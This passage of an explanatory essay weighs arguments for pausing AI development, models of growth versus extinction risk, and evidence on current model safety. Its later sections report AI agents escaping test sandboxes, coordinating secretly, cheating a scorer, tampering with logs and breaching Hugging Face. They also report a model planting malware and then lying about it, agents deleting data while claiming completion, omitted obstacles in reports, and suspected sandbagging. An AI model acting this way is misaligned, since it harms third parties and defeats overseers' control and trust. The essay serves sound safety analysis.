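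Aguirre would also stop developers from building stronger models, but he starts by granting that people can control the current ones. Supporters of precaution don't grant that, so their argument can count against models already on sale.

### The burden of proof

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this with Altman's August 2025 decision on whether to release GPT-5. In Altman's case, nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk, the stakes were vastly higher, and he hadn't asked the people whose lives he might be risking, as the driver had. Häggström thinks all three differences strengthen the case for restraint. Whether the higher stakes do is debatable,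 because a useful AI model also offers far more than five minutes saved.

OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no catastrophe followed. Häggström had already said that such an outcome wouldn't reassure him. He thinks earlier releases went well mostly because the models weren't capable enough to seriously challenge the companies' safety tests. The record of releases without a catastrophe is also too short to rule out small risks. If each release carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, ten in a row would still pass without one about 90% of the time (0.99^10). The record is better evidence against very high risks, because at 20% per release, ten in a row would pass without a catastrophe only about 11% of the time.

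The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of AI. His own is 2%, and he accepts some risk because he thinks AI might save people from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give a figure for himself, but he puts the current risk well into double digits and considers that far too high. He also warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to each new model separately, because after 35 releases at 2% each, the chance of survival would be just under half.

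Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström takes that number seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. It could rule out even crossing a street, which has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe. He wants developers to show that the risk is small, but doesn't require them to show that it is zero.

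Tamlyn Hunt asked for more in *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion piece published in Scientific American before GPT-5. He argued that any safety measure would be only probabilistic and that a superintelligence would exploit the smallest gap. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's work on AI safety, told him that nothing in the real world is perfect, only good enough or not good enough. The weakness in Hunt's standard is that no developer could ever offer certainty, so a rule that demanded it would be a permanent ban.

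A developer could in principle meet Häggström's standard, but Häggström doesn't say how. He thinks present tests can't show that a model meets it, because no finite set of tests covers everything a model will encounter, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. If he is right, GPT-5 and every stronger model that companies have released since fail his standard. Consistent supporters of precaution would then want to restrict or withdraw those models until someone found a better way to show that they are safe.

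Häggström also asks whether the public has agreed to the risk. Doctors need each patient's informed consent, but giving everyone on Earth a similar veto would stop every large project. He therefore calls for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

### Superintelligence built by present methods

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has one of the most pessimistic views of AI's direction. Scher told TVW that if people built superintelligence with current methods and understanding, "it would go catastrophically wrong". Current methods are a problem because developers train a model's behaviour without directly specifying its aims, and can't reliably identify them afterwards.

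Häggström sets out the reasoning behind this kind of fear. Machines could become far better than people at everything needed to take over the world, possibly fairly soon. If developers fail to give such a machine the right goals, it may develop very different ones. High intelligence seems compatible with almost any goal, so a more intelligent system would not necessarily be kinder. Staying switched on and gathering resources make almost any goal easier to achieve, so a system could resist its operators even if nobody had trained it to seek power.

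These are good reasons to think a takeover is possible, but they don't show that it is nearly certain. It would be nearly certain only if developers' methods also kept failing as models improved, and Amodei and MIRI disagree about whether they will.

The precautionary argument doesn't depend on settling this. Scher says that in a survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median AI researcher put the chance that AI "kills us all" at around 10% if development continues. The researchers were guessing, and their figure is far below MIRI's own level of alarm, but it is still five times Aaronson's limit.

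### Stopping before the danger is clear

Häggström's image of a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon is about timing as well as risk. *Stop AI Now*, which credits a similar image to Bengio, argues that there may be no cliff, but that if there is one, it could be anywhere. A driver can avoid it only by going slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see.

Strictly, that is an argument for driving very slowly rather than stopping, since a driver at walking pace with good brakes could carry on. Whether developers should stop altogether therefore depends on how early they could recognise a dangerous model and how quickly they could halt once they did.

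Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, doubts that a pause would take effect quickly. In *AI pause the case for ASAP*, Grace (2026) replies to people who favour a pause, but not yet. Some of them want safety researchers to have the best possible AI to work with during the pause. Some think political support for a pause will run out once governments have used it, or that the public will turn against safety work if a pause looks needless. Others don't think the models are dangerous yet.

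Grace answers that nobody can start a pause the moment they decide it is necessary, and that the models will keep improving while governments organise one. Governments that had organised one pause would find it easier to organise another, and people who now believe that technological progress is unstoppable would have seen that it isn't. She thinks some models already seem somewhat dangerous, and that waiting until everyone is confident of the danger would mean starting very late.

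Stopping too late is a worse mistake than stopping too early, as Aguirre also argues, because scaling can resume after an early stop but there may be no second chance after a late one. Uncertainty about the danger is therefore a reason to stop sooner. Organising a pause would also take time, and models could keep improving in the meantime. If governments took a year to agree, and models' time horizons kept doubling every 89 days, as METR estimated in January, the models would by then manage tasks about 17 times as long.

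This reasoning assumes that an early stop does little harm and is easy to reverse. One of Grace's readers worried that a pause at a time of low risk would let China catch up and discredit the idea of pausing, and thought it was about as likely to hurt the chances of a later pause as to help them. Another pointed out that government restrictions on public life during the Covid pandemic seem to have hardened opposition to new ones. The June order that cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models suggests that the US government could act against US companies very quickly. A lasting agreement with China would take much longer, because each country would need ways to check that the other was complying.

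Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues against waiting to pause until AI reaches human level, because he expects a pause to be harder to achieve by then. Some people favor waiting because human-level AI could help with safety research. A commenter on Grace's post suggests that a later pause would be harder partly because advanced AI could fill the internet with persuasive articles against it.

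Lifland's plan to pause at once and then negotiate does more to address the worry about China than a simple halt does. The American pause would be meant partly to convince China that the United States was serious. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed set on racing to superintelligence regardless. Even then, they would go as slowly as they could without losing the lead, while the government looked for ways to slow China down. But someone would have to decide when the talks had failed, and companies with idle chips would want that decision made early.

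Häggström thinks companies should stop even without an agreement. He supports a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), which was debated publicly in late 2026. According to Häggström, the blogger Scott Alexander started the debate with an essay against the strategy, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote replies defending it.

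### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, applies the burden of proof to superintelligence alone. It calls for a ban that would end only once there was broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support.

Because lifting the ban requires consensus, it would remain in place while experts disagree as sharply as LeCun and Scher do, even if a developer had convinced half the field. The statement doesn't specify how to measure scientific agreement or public support, or who would lift the ban. It also doesn't cover weaker models, so people can sign it whether or not they think today's models are safe.

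The institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults around the same time. In it, 64% said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. About 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

The result shows that very few Americans wanted a race, but it is weaker evidence for a pause. The 64% combines people who want to wait with people who want a permanent ban. People can also easily agree that something should be "proven safe" when the question omits the downsides of waiting for proof, such as delayed cures for disease. The institute was campaigning on the issue, and the survey came before the incidents of 2026. The question also wasn't about the models people were already using.

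### The precautionary principle and its critics

The idea that builders must prove safety has a longer history in environmental policy, where it is part of a family of rules called the precautionary principle. A mild version appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. This allows early action without specifying who bears the burden of proof. Stronger versions put that burden on whoever wants to do the risky thing.

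Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the precautionary principle would forbid every option, including caution. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until it has passed long trials protects some patients from side effects, but other patients may die for lack of the drug. If every choice that could cause serious harm is forbidden, the regulator can neither approve the drug nor withhold it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems clear only because people focus on the risk they have noticed and overlook the others.

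This objection applies to AI because a pause could leave people exposed for longer to diseases and other dangers that better AI might have reduced. Deaths during a pause are irreversible too, so irreversibility alone can't justify stopping.

Defenders of precaution can reply by limiting the principle to catastrophes. Sunstein himself accepts a version of this. When nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, he thinks it can make sense to guard against the worst one, provided that the precautions aren't too costly or dangerous themselves. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner borrows three conditions from John Rawls for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. People have no reliable probabilities, the other options have outcomes that nobody could accept, and people care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option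 secures. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

Human extinction is unacceptable if anything is, and estimates of its probability are unreliable. People such as Kaplan and Newport would deny that the threat is realistic. For those who think it is, the hardest condition to judge is how much people care about the gains from AI. Someone with a comfortable life may not care much about becoming 50 times richer, but someone with cancer cares a great deal about a cure.

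### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones models this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), where people can run a powerful AI for as many years as they choose. Consumption per person grows at a rate *g* while the AI runs, but each year it runs there is a probability *d* that everyone dies. If people survive, they keep their higher standard of living for good.

The remaining ingredient is the value of a year of life, *v*, which Jones measures in years of consumption. American estimates put a year of life at about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6. Another year of AI is then worth having if the extra growth exceeds the expected loss of life:

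*g* > *d* × *v*

As people get richer, each additional dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Jones first assumes "log utility", under which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life then rises from *v* to *v* + *gT* after *T* years of running the AI. People should stop when *d* × (*v* + *gT*) has risen to equal *g*, so the best time to run it is

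*T* = 1/*d* − *v*/*g*

If this comes out negative, they shouldn't run it at all.

Suppose that growth is 10% a year and the risk is 1% a year. Then *T* is 100 − 60 = 40 years. Over that time consumption rises about 55-fold, and the chance of surviving is e^(−0.4), or about 67%. So people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for 55 times the consumption. If the risk is 2% a year, *T* is 50 − 60 = −10, and they should never switch the AI on. The break-even risk is *g*/*v*, or about 1.7% a year. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration, and nobody can estimate the danger of future AI precisely enough to say whether it is above or below 1.7%.

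The result changes greatly if extra wealth loses its value faster. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ, which is 1 for log utility. When γ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, however much people consume. Jones calculated the following results for a risk of 1% a year.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Best time to run the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction |
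|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

At 2% a year, the answer is not to run the AI in any of these cases.

Under log utility, making the AI safer would also, oddly, raise the total chance of extinction. If developers halved the danger, so that *d* fell to 0.5%, the best running time would grow to 140 years for the sake of further growth, and the total chance of extinction would rise to about 50%. Log utility also implies that if AI could make consumption infinite, people would accept any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing. These results are good reasons to prefer the more cautious rows of the table.

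In a second version of the model, people face the whole risk of extinction once, when they adopt the AI. With γ at 2 and growth of 10%, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. Infinite consumption raises that limit only to 7.1%, because well-being is already near its ceiling. But if AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the limit rises to 29% with growth still at 10%. This is because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones describes them as being in the same units as the risk of extinction.

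The model therefore supports precaution quite strongly if AI mainly makes people richer, but much less if it helps them live longer. This answers part of the question Gardiner's conditions leave open, because once people live comfortably, most of what they could still gain is a longer life.

Jones acknowledges that his calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. He also acknowledges that it leaves out the possibility that waiting lowers the risk. Suppose a few years of safety research cut *d* from 2% to 1%. Someone with log utility, who should not run the AI at all at 2%, should run it for 40 years at 1%, so the original advice not to run it would have amounted to advice to wait.

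Later models add the possibility that a pause improves safety. One is Houlden's (2024) *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. A correction from August 2025 reports that the original code had an error and that the best pause is longer than zero in some of the cases he considers. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares the danger of launching advanced AI with the other dangers people face while they wait. In such a model, waiting another year makes sense as long as that year's safety work raises the chance of a good launch by more than the year's other dangers lower the chance of reaching it. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk than that.

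### What waiting costs in lives

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about the subject, develops the selfish version in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only the interests of people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. Refusing is also dangerous, and the best time to operate depends on how fast the surgeons are improving.

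His simplest calculation gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it lengthens the average life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The conclusion depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful superintelligence gave people only 20 more years than they would otherwise have had, the limit would be 33%.

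That calculation compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. In his basic model, the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe if people launch today, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ and *m*₁, which he sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. The formula gives these delays:

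| Yearly fall in the risk | Delay if the risk starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% | If it starts at 80% | Risk at launch after a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

The longest delays come when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because very fast research makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow research usually makes it pointless. The last column is more disturbing because it shows that when research is slow, the best policy for people alive today can be to launch at a risk that almost no regulator would tolerate.

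The assumed death rate overstates the harm of delay, at least for short waits. A rate of 1/40 would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of eight billion, but Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million. The assumed rate is too high because he spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today won't die for decades. At 62 million deaths a year, waiting another year benefits existing people if it lowers the risk of extinction by roughly 0.7 percentage points. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, they should keep waiting until it falls to about 6%, rather than the 19% implied by the 1/40 rate.

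Even that estimate assumes that a successful superintelligence would stop almost all deaths immediately. Bostrom notes that new medicines normally need long trials and then take time to reach the whole world, though he makes this point about AI that falls just short of superintelligence. Cures could also come from weaker AI or ordinary research. Bostrom calculates that if age-related decline were to fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would be no deadlier than waiting less than ten years is now. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. Aguirre hopes for similar progress from AI tools, so the harm from delay depends partly on how much medicine can achieve with models like today's.

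Bostrom also argues that people who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer to launch superintelligence, unless they expect it to make life much better as well as longer. People reluctant to risk the years they already have should also wait longer. The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable, and Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the best date forward. A pause is therefore partly a decision about whose lives to put at risk, which makes Häggström's demand for public consent harder to satisfy.

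Bostrom favours moving quickly until superintelligence is nearly ready, then pausing for months or a few years before using it fully. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the actual system. Grace and Dickens would stop much sooner because they doubt that people could stop at that point. The July break-in at Hugging Face is another reason to doubt his timing, since it happened during a test. A pause just before full deployment may come after the system has already had a chance to do harm.

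These calculations leave out future generations. In a note to the online version, Bostrom stresses that any overall judgment would have to include other important considerations, and he has told readers that he wouldn't call this standpoint the correct one. Häggström cites Bostrom's earlier estimate that 10^16 people might still live on Earth. If they are counted, a one-in-a-million risk means ten billion expected deaths. But Häggström no longer relies on that argument because he thinks the danger to people alive today is reason enough, a claim that Bostrom's new paper challenges.

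Giving more weight to the future doesn't always favour precaution. In Jones's model, it pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI only makes people richer, but if AI also doubles life expectancy, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%. Jones gets this extreme result by counting the future almost as much as the present, so the longer lives of later generations outweigh nearly everything else.

### The fear that a pause never ends

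All these calculations assume that people will build superintelligence once the risk is low enough. Bostrom fears that they might not. A short moratorium could become a permanent ban, or governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. He compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps finding reasons to wait another minute. The delay could go on indefinitely even if everyone involved were perfectly consistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may prefer to wait a few decades, and by then their successors will have the same preference.

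The better a pause prevents cheating, the greater the danger that it becomes permanent. A leading company that stops alone can pause only until its rivals catch up. A government can stop a whole industry for much longer, and a worldwide agreement with strict enforcement would leave nowhere for development to continue.

Supporters of precaution can answer that a later generation could repeal a ban, and most say they want a ban to end eventually. Lifland wants to wait until people know with high confidence how to build such systems safely. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the MIRI researchers who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, appear to favour building superintelligence eventually, according to Bostrom, although they propose a treaty with no end date.

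A pause meant to be temporary still needs a workable way to end. Developers barred from building the next system have fewer chances to gather evidence about how it behaves, so a strict burden of proof could block the research needed to meet it. Allowing experiments on small or closely confined models would help if the findings also held for larger ones. A fixed end date would prevent a permanent ban more reliably, but companies could then resume scaling on that date even if nobody had shown that it was safe.

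## How safe the current models are

People have to agree on how safe a model must be before anyone can show that it is safe. Companies, regulators and critics use different standards, so the same model can pass one and fail another.

### What "safe enough" could mean

Companies mostly judge a model against their own capability thresholds, and they may still sell a model that crosses one. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, and sold it with extra protections. By this standard, a model is safe enough if its developer thinks the safeguards match the model's abilities.

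The developer also decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached the company's threshold for accelerating AI research, days after METR estimated that AI research and development inside Anthropic had sped up by a factor of about 1.9. Mowshowitz argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that, given METR's report, Anthropic couldn't be confident that the model was below the threshold.

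Another standard is how much danger a model adds to what people already accept. Criminals can use search engines too, and automated tools found software flaws long before language models did, so it would be unfair to blame AI for all the harm it contributes to. But the comparison needs a fixed baseline, because if each model only has to be little worse than the one before, the danger can grow a lot without any model failing. The standard also fits loss of control poorly, because search engines have never done anything comparable to breaking into another company's computers to improve a test score.

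A safety case is more demanding, because the developer has to argue for safety step by step. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to being one for loss of control. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly, that the faults it knows about should cause little damage, and that it is very unlikely to have missed a severe fault affecting all of a model's behaviour. It thinks its monitoring and security would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved only in particular situations.

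Critics can dispute a particular step of such an argument, and Anthropic itself lists several weak points. Models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, and they may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

### Whether models stay within their instructions

The clearest case in which they didn't is the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards, in environments meant to keep the agents apart and offline. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI writes that the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, gained internet access, and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model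 of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI to produce METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In his summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, they had developed a way to cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports METR's findings that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 agents took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

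Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. His account is good evidence against malice, and some people find the motive reassuring. But OpenAI hadn't authorised any of the agent's actions, and a system is controllable only if its operators can direct it and tell whether it is obeying.

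OpenAI also had time to notice the behaviour, which CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before the attack. The article also reports that OpenAI considers the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI argues that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the attack, which would mean that customers had better protection than OpenAI's own research computers.

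Anthropic found smaller failures of the same sort in its records. In July, it searched about 141,000 test transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident that the search missed, involving an early version of Opus 4.6 in January. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

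In all four cases, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. A model that believes it is in a simulation has less reason to hold back, so these incidents are weaker evidence of bad aims than the one at OpenAI. They are still evidence of poor control, because nobody found the January incident for about seven months. The reassuring result of the larger search depends partly on Claude's ability to recognise misconduct by Claude. Anthropic has given METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, at first for eight weeks.

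The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government body that tests frontier models. In late July it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times on several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

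Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that this time the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, as was standard in its tests then, and that the safeguards used in Anthropic's ordinary products were off. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), so the behaviour wasn't rare under these conditions. That figure doesn't apply to office work, where no one asks the model to break into anything.

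According to the institute's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the attempts failed and did no known harm, and it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into someone else's software project. The Record reports that when a user of the code-sharing site GitHub publicly identified the code as malware, the agent removed evidence, claimed it had included the code by accident, and arranged fake endorsements. Even if the model thought this was an exercise, it could evidently keep up a deception when challenged.

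Developers have since made progress on this fault. Anthropic tested models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running software), where most tasks were impossible without breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber for security research. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI trained the model to act only on targets a researcher has authorised, and tested it partly on a scenario that draws on the July attack.

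Less dramatic failures continue. On 17 November, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards. Mowshowitz quotes its finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI also warns that this could become serious in AI research, where a misleading account of an experiment might look like ordinary work, pass every check and weaken the safety measures on later models.

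Later that month, users claimed that Claude was quietly sabotaging their projects, which Anthropic denied. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) contains the most detailed complaint. Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper, says his staff told Claude to keep every preference about looks that members had listed, unless doing so hurt accuracy. He says Claude agreed, but its helper agents labelled ethnicity and skin tone as protected traits, and another agent deleted the skin-tone preferences. Claude later drafted a message saying every preference had been included. By Keeper's count, about 6.5% of the members who had listed preferences about looks lost all of them.

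The evidence is weak, because Kozloski asked a rival company's model to look for sabotage and then summarise the logs. Even if his timeline is accurate, the agents could as easily have failed to pass on a decision as resisted one. Either way, Keeper's staff would have been unable to correct a mistake while Claude was telling them there wasn't one.

### Anthropic's ratings of the risk

Anthropic rated the loss-of-control risk from Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, "very low but not negligible". It didn't think the model had dangerous, coherent goals or was deceptive enough to invalidate the tests.

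In July, Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 5 "very low" because, according to its *System Card* (2026), the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which already had that rating, and showed no new worrying tendencies. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes a qualification that the risk was higher than for models before Mythos Preview, an earlier model.

This reasoning applied one model's rating to another, so it was only as reliable as the original rating. The card is dated 24 July, the day before the British test runs began. Nearly all of the unauthorised actions in those runs came from Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards.

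By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the recent incidents had made the company less certain. Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, and Mythos 5.2 have the same rating.

Anthropic made the change because it had learned that its confidence in the older models was too high. The change doesn't mean that the newer models behave worse, and on the sandbox test they behave much better. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting its overconfidence, but people who relied on its "very low" judgment in July couldn't have known that it would withdraw that judgment within weeks.

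### Whether models can help people do great harm

A perfectly obedient model could still be dangerous if someone used it to do harm. The evidence for this is strongest in cybersecurity. PyTorchKR's *Path to Astra* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's announcement, says that GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier models had reached only "High", the level below "Critical". OpenAI's rules require safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, as well as before its release. GPT-6.2 Astra is also rated Critical.

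The AI Security Institute recently gave GPT-6.2 Astra its hardest cyber test, a simulated company network that took five months to build. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, citing The Guardian, reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, at an average cost of about $168. GPT-6 Astra had also succeeded every time, but more slowly, and OpenAI's earlier models never had. The institute's head, Henry de Zoete, had expected the test to remain unsolved for at least several months.

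The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against carrying out cyberattacks. The network was smaller and simpler than a real company's. No security team was watching for intruders, so the test didn't show whether the model could have stayed unnoticed. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks many real networks are probably less well protected than this one.

Without safeguards, Astra is far more capable than the tools attackers had a year ago, so whether it is acceptably safe depends on how well its safeguards work. OpenAI reserves the least restricted version for a small group that it approves separately. But the company found that GPT-6.2 had become easier to jailbreak, or talk out of its safeguards. It adjusted the models' refusals in response, but according to Mowshowitz this only partly fixed the problem. A company's own safeguards also offer no protection against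 an open-weight model of similar ability.

Defenders gain from the same skills. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Help Net Security that each round of work with Claude in 2026 had left fewer and subtler bugs to find in Firefox. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defenders can gain the advantage, at least in organisations with Mozilla's expertise.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it is somewhat uncertain about CB-2. Fable, the public version, blocks most questions about biology research.

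Anthropic checked Mythos 5.2 against CB-2 by giving teams of experts 16 hours to work with it on two difficult problems, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other involving rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In each exercise, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without it. But no team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept overestimating how original its ideas were.

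Mowshowitz agrees that this falls short of CB-2. He wants to know what result would have crossed the threshold, because Anthropic hasn't specified one. If the estimated saving keeps nearly doubling from one model to the next, the company will soon need an answer.

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra High for biology and has begun preparing for a model that reaches Critical. Two outside testers reached different results on Astra. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both improvements and declines. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of these tests and deliberately held back, which researchers call sandbagging. That would explain the different results, but so would ordinary differences between the tests.

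In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet and language models from mid-2025 or the internet alone. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that resembled parts of the work of producing a virus. About 5% of the group with language models completed the core tasks, compared with almost 7% of the group without them, and the difference was not statistically significant.

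The design is good because it measures exactly what AI adds to existing technology. But only about four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It also provides little evidence about the models of December 2026, which are much more capable and can plan and check long pieces of work. It doesn't cover people with some training, who may gain more from a model because they can tell good advice from bad. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models.

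### Whether anyone can tell

All of these judgments depend on tests, and the tests have problems. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's November warning that a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it". For example, a test that only counts refusals gives a perfect score to a model that turns away a suicidal user, and a test with a single question misses a model that refuses at first but gives in by the fifth message.

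Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026) describes how Anthropic measures this in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator reviews each transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. For Opus 5, 32% of transcripts scored 6 or more. That share has risen since, while misbehaviour on the sandbox test has fallen.

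| Model | Broke out of the weakened sandbox | Awareness of a test shaped a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% of scenarios | 35% of transcripts |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

The figures give little support to the idea that the models have merely learned to behave when someone is watching. Between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, breakouts fell by about 18 percentage points while test awareness rose by one point, so more frequent recognition of tests can't explain much of the improvement. Training may still have changed what the models do once they recognise a test, without changing their behaviour elsewhere. The two columns also come from different sets of tests.

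Cheema mainly complains that Anthropic reports how often awareness of being tested affects a model's choices but says almost nothing about how. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or worse if it concludes that nothing real is at stake, as Claude may have done in the incidents where its instructions described a simulation. Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. Researchers could check this by comparing a model's conduct in tests it recognises with its conduct in similar tests it doesn't. Until they publish such comparisons, no one can say with any confidence whether a good test result overstates or understates how well a model usually behaves.

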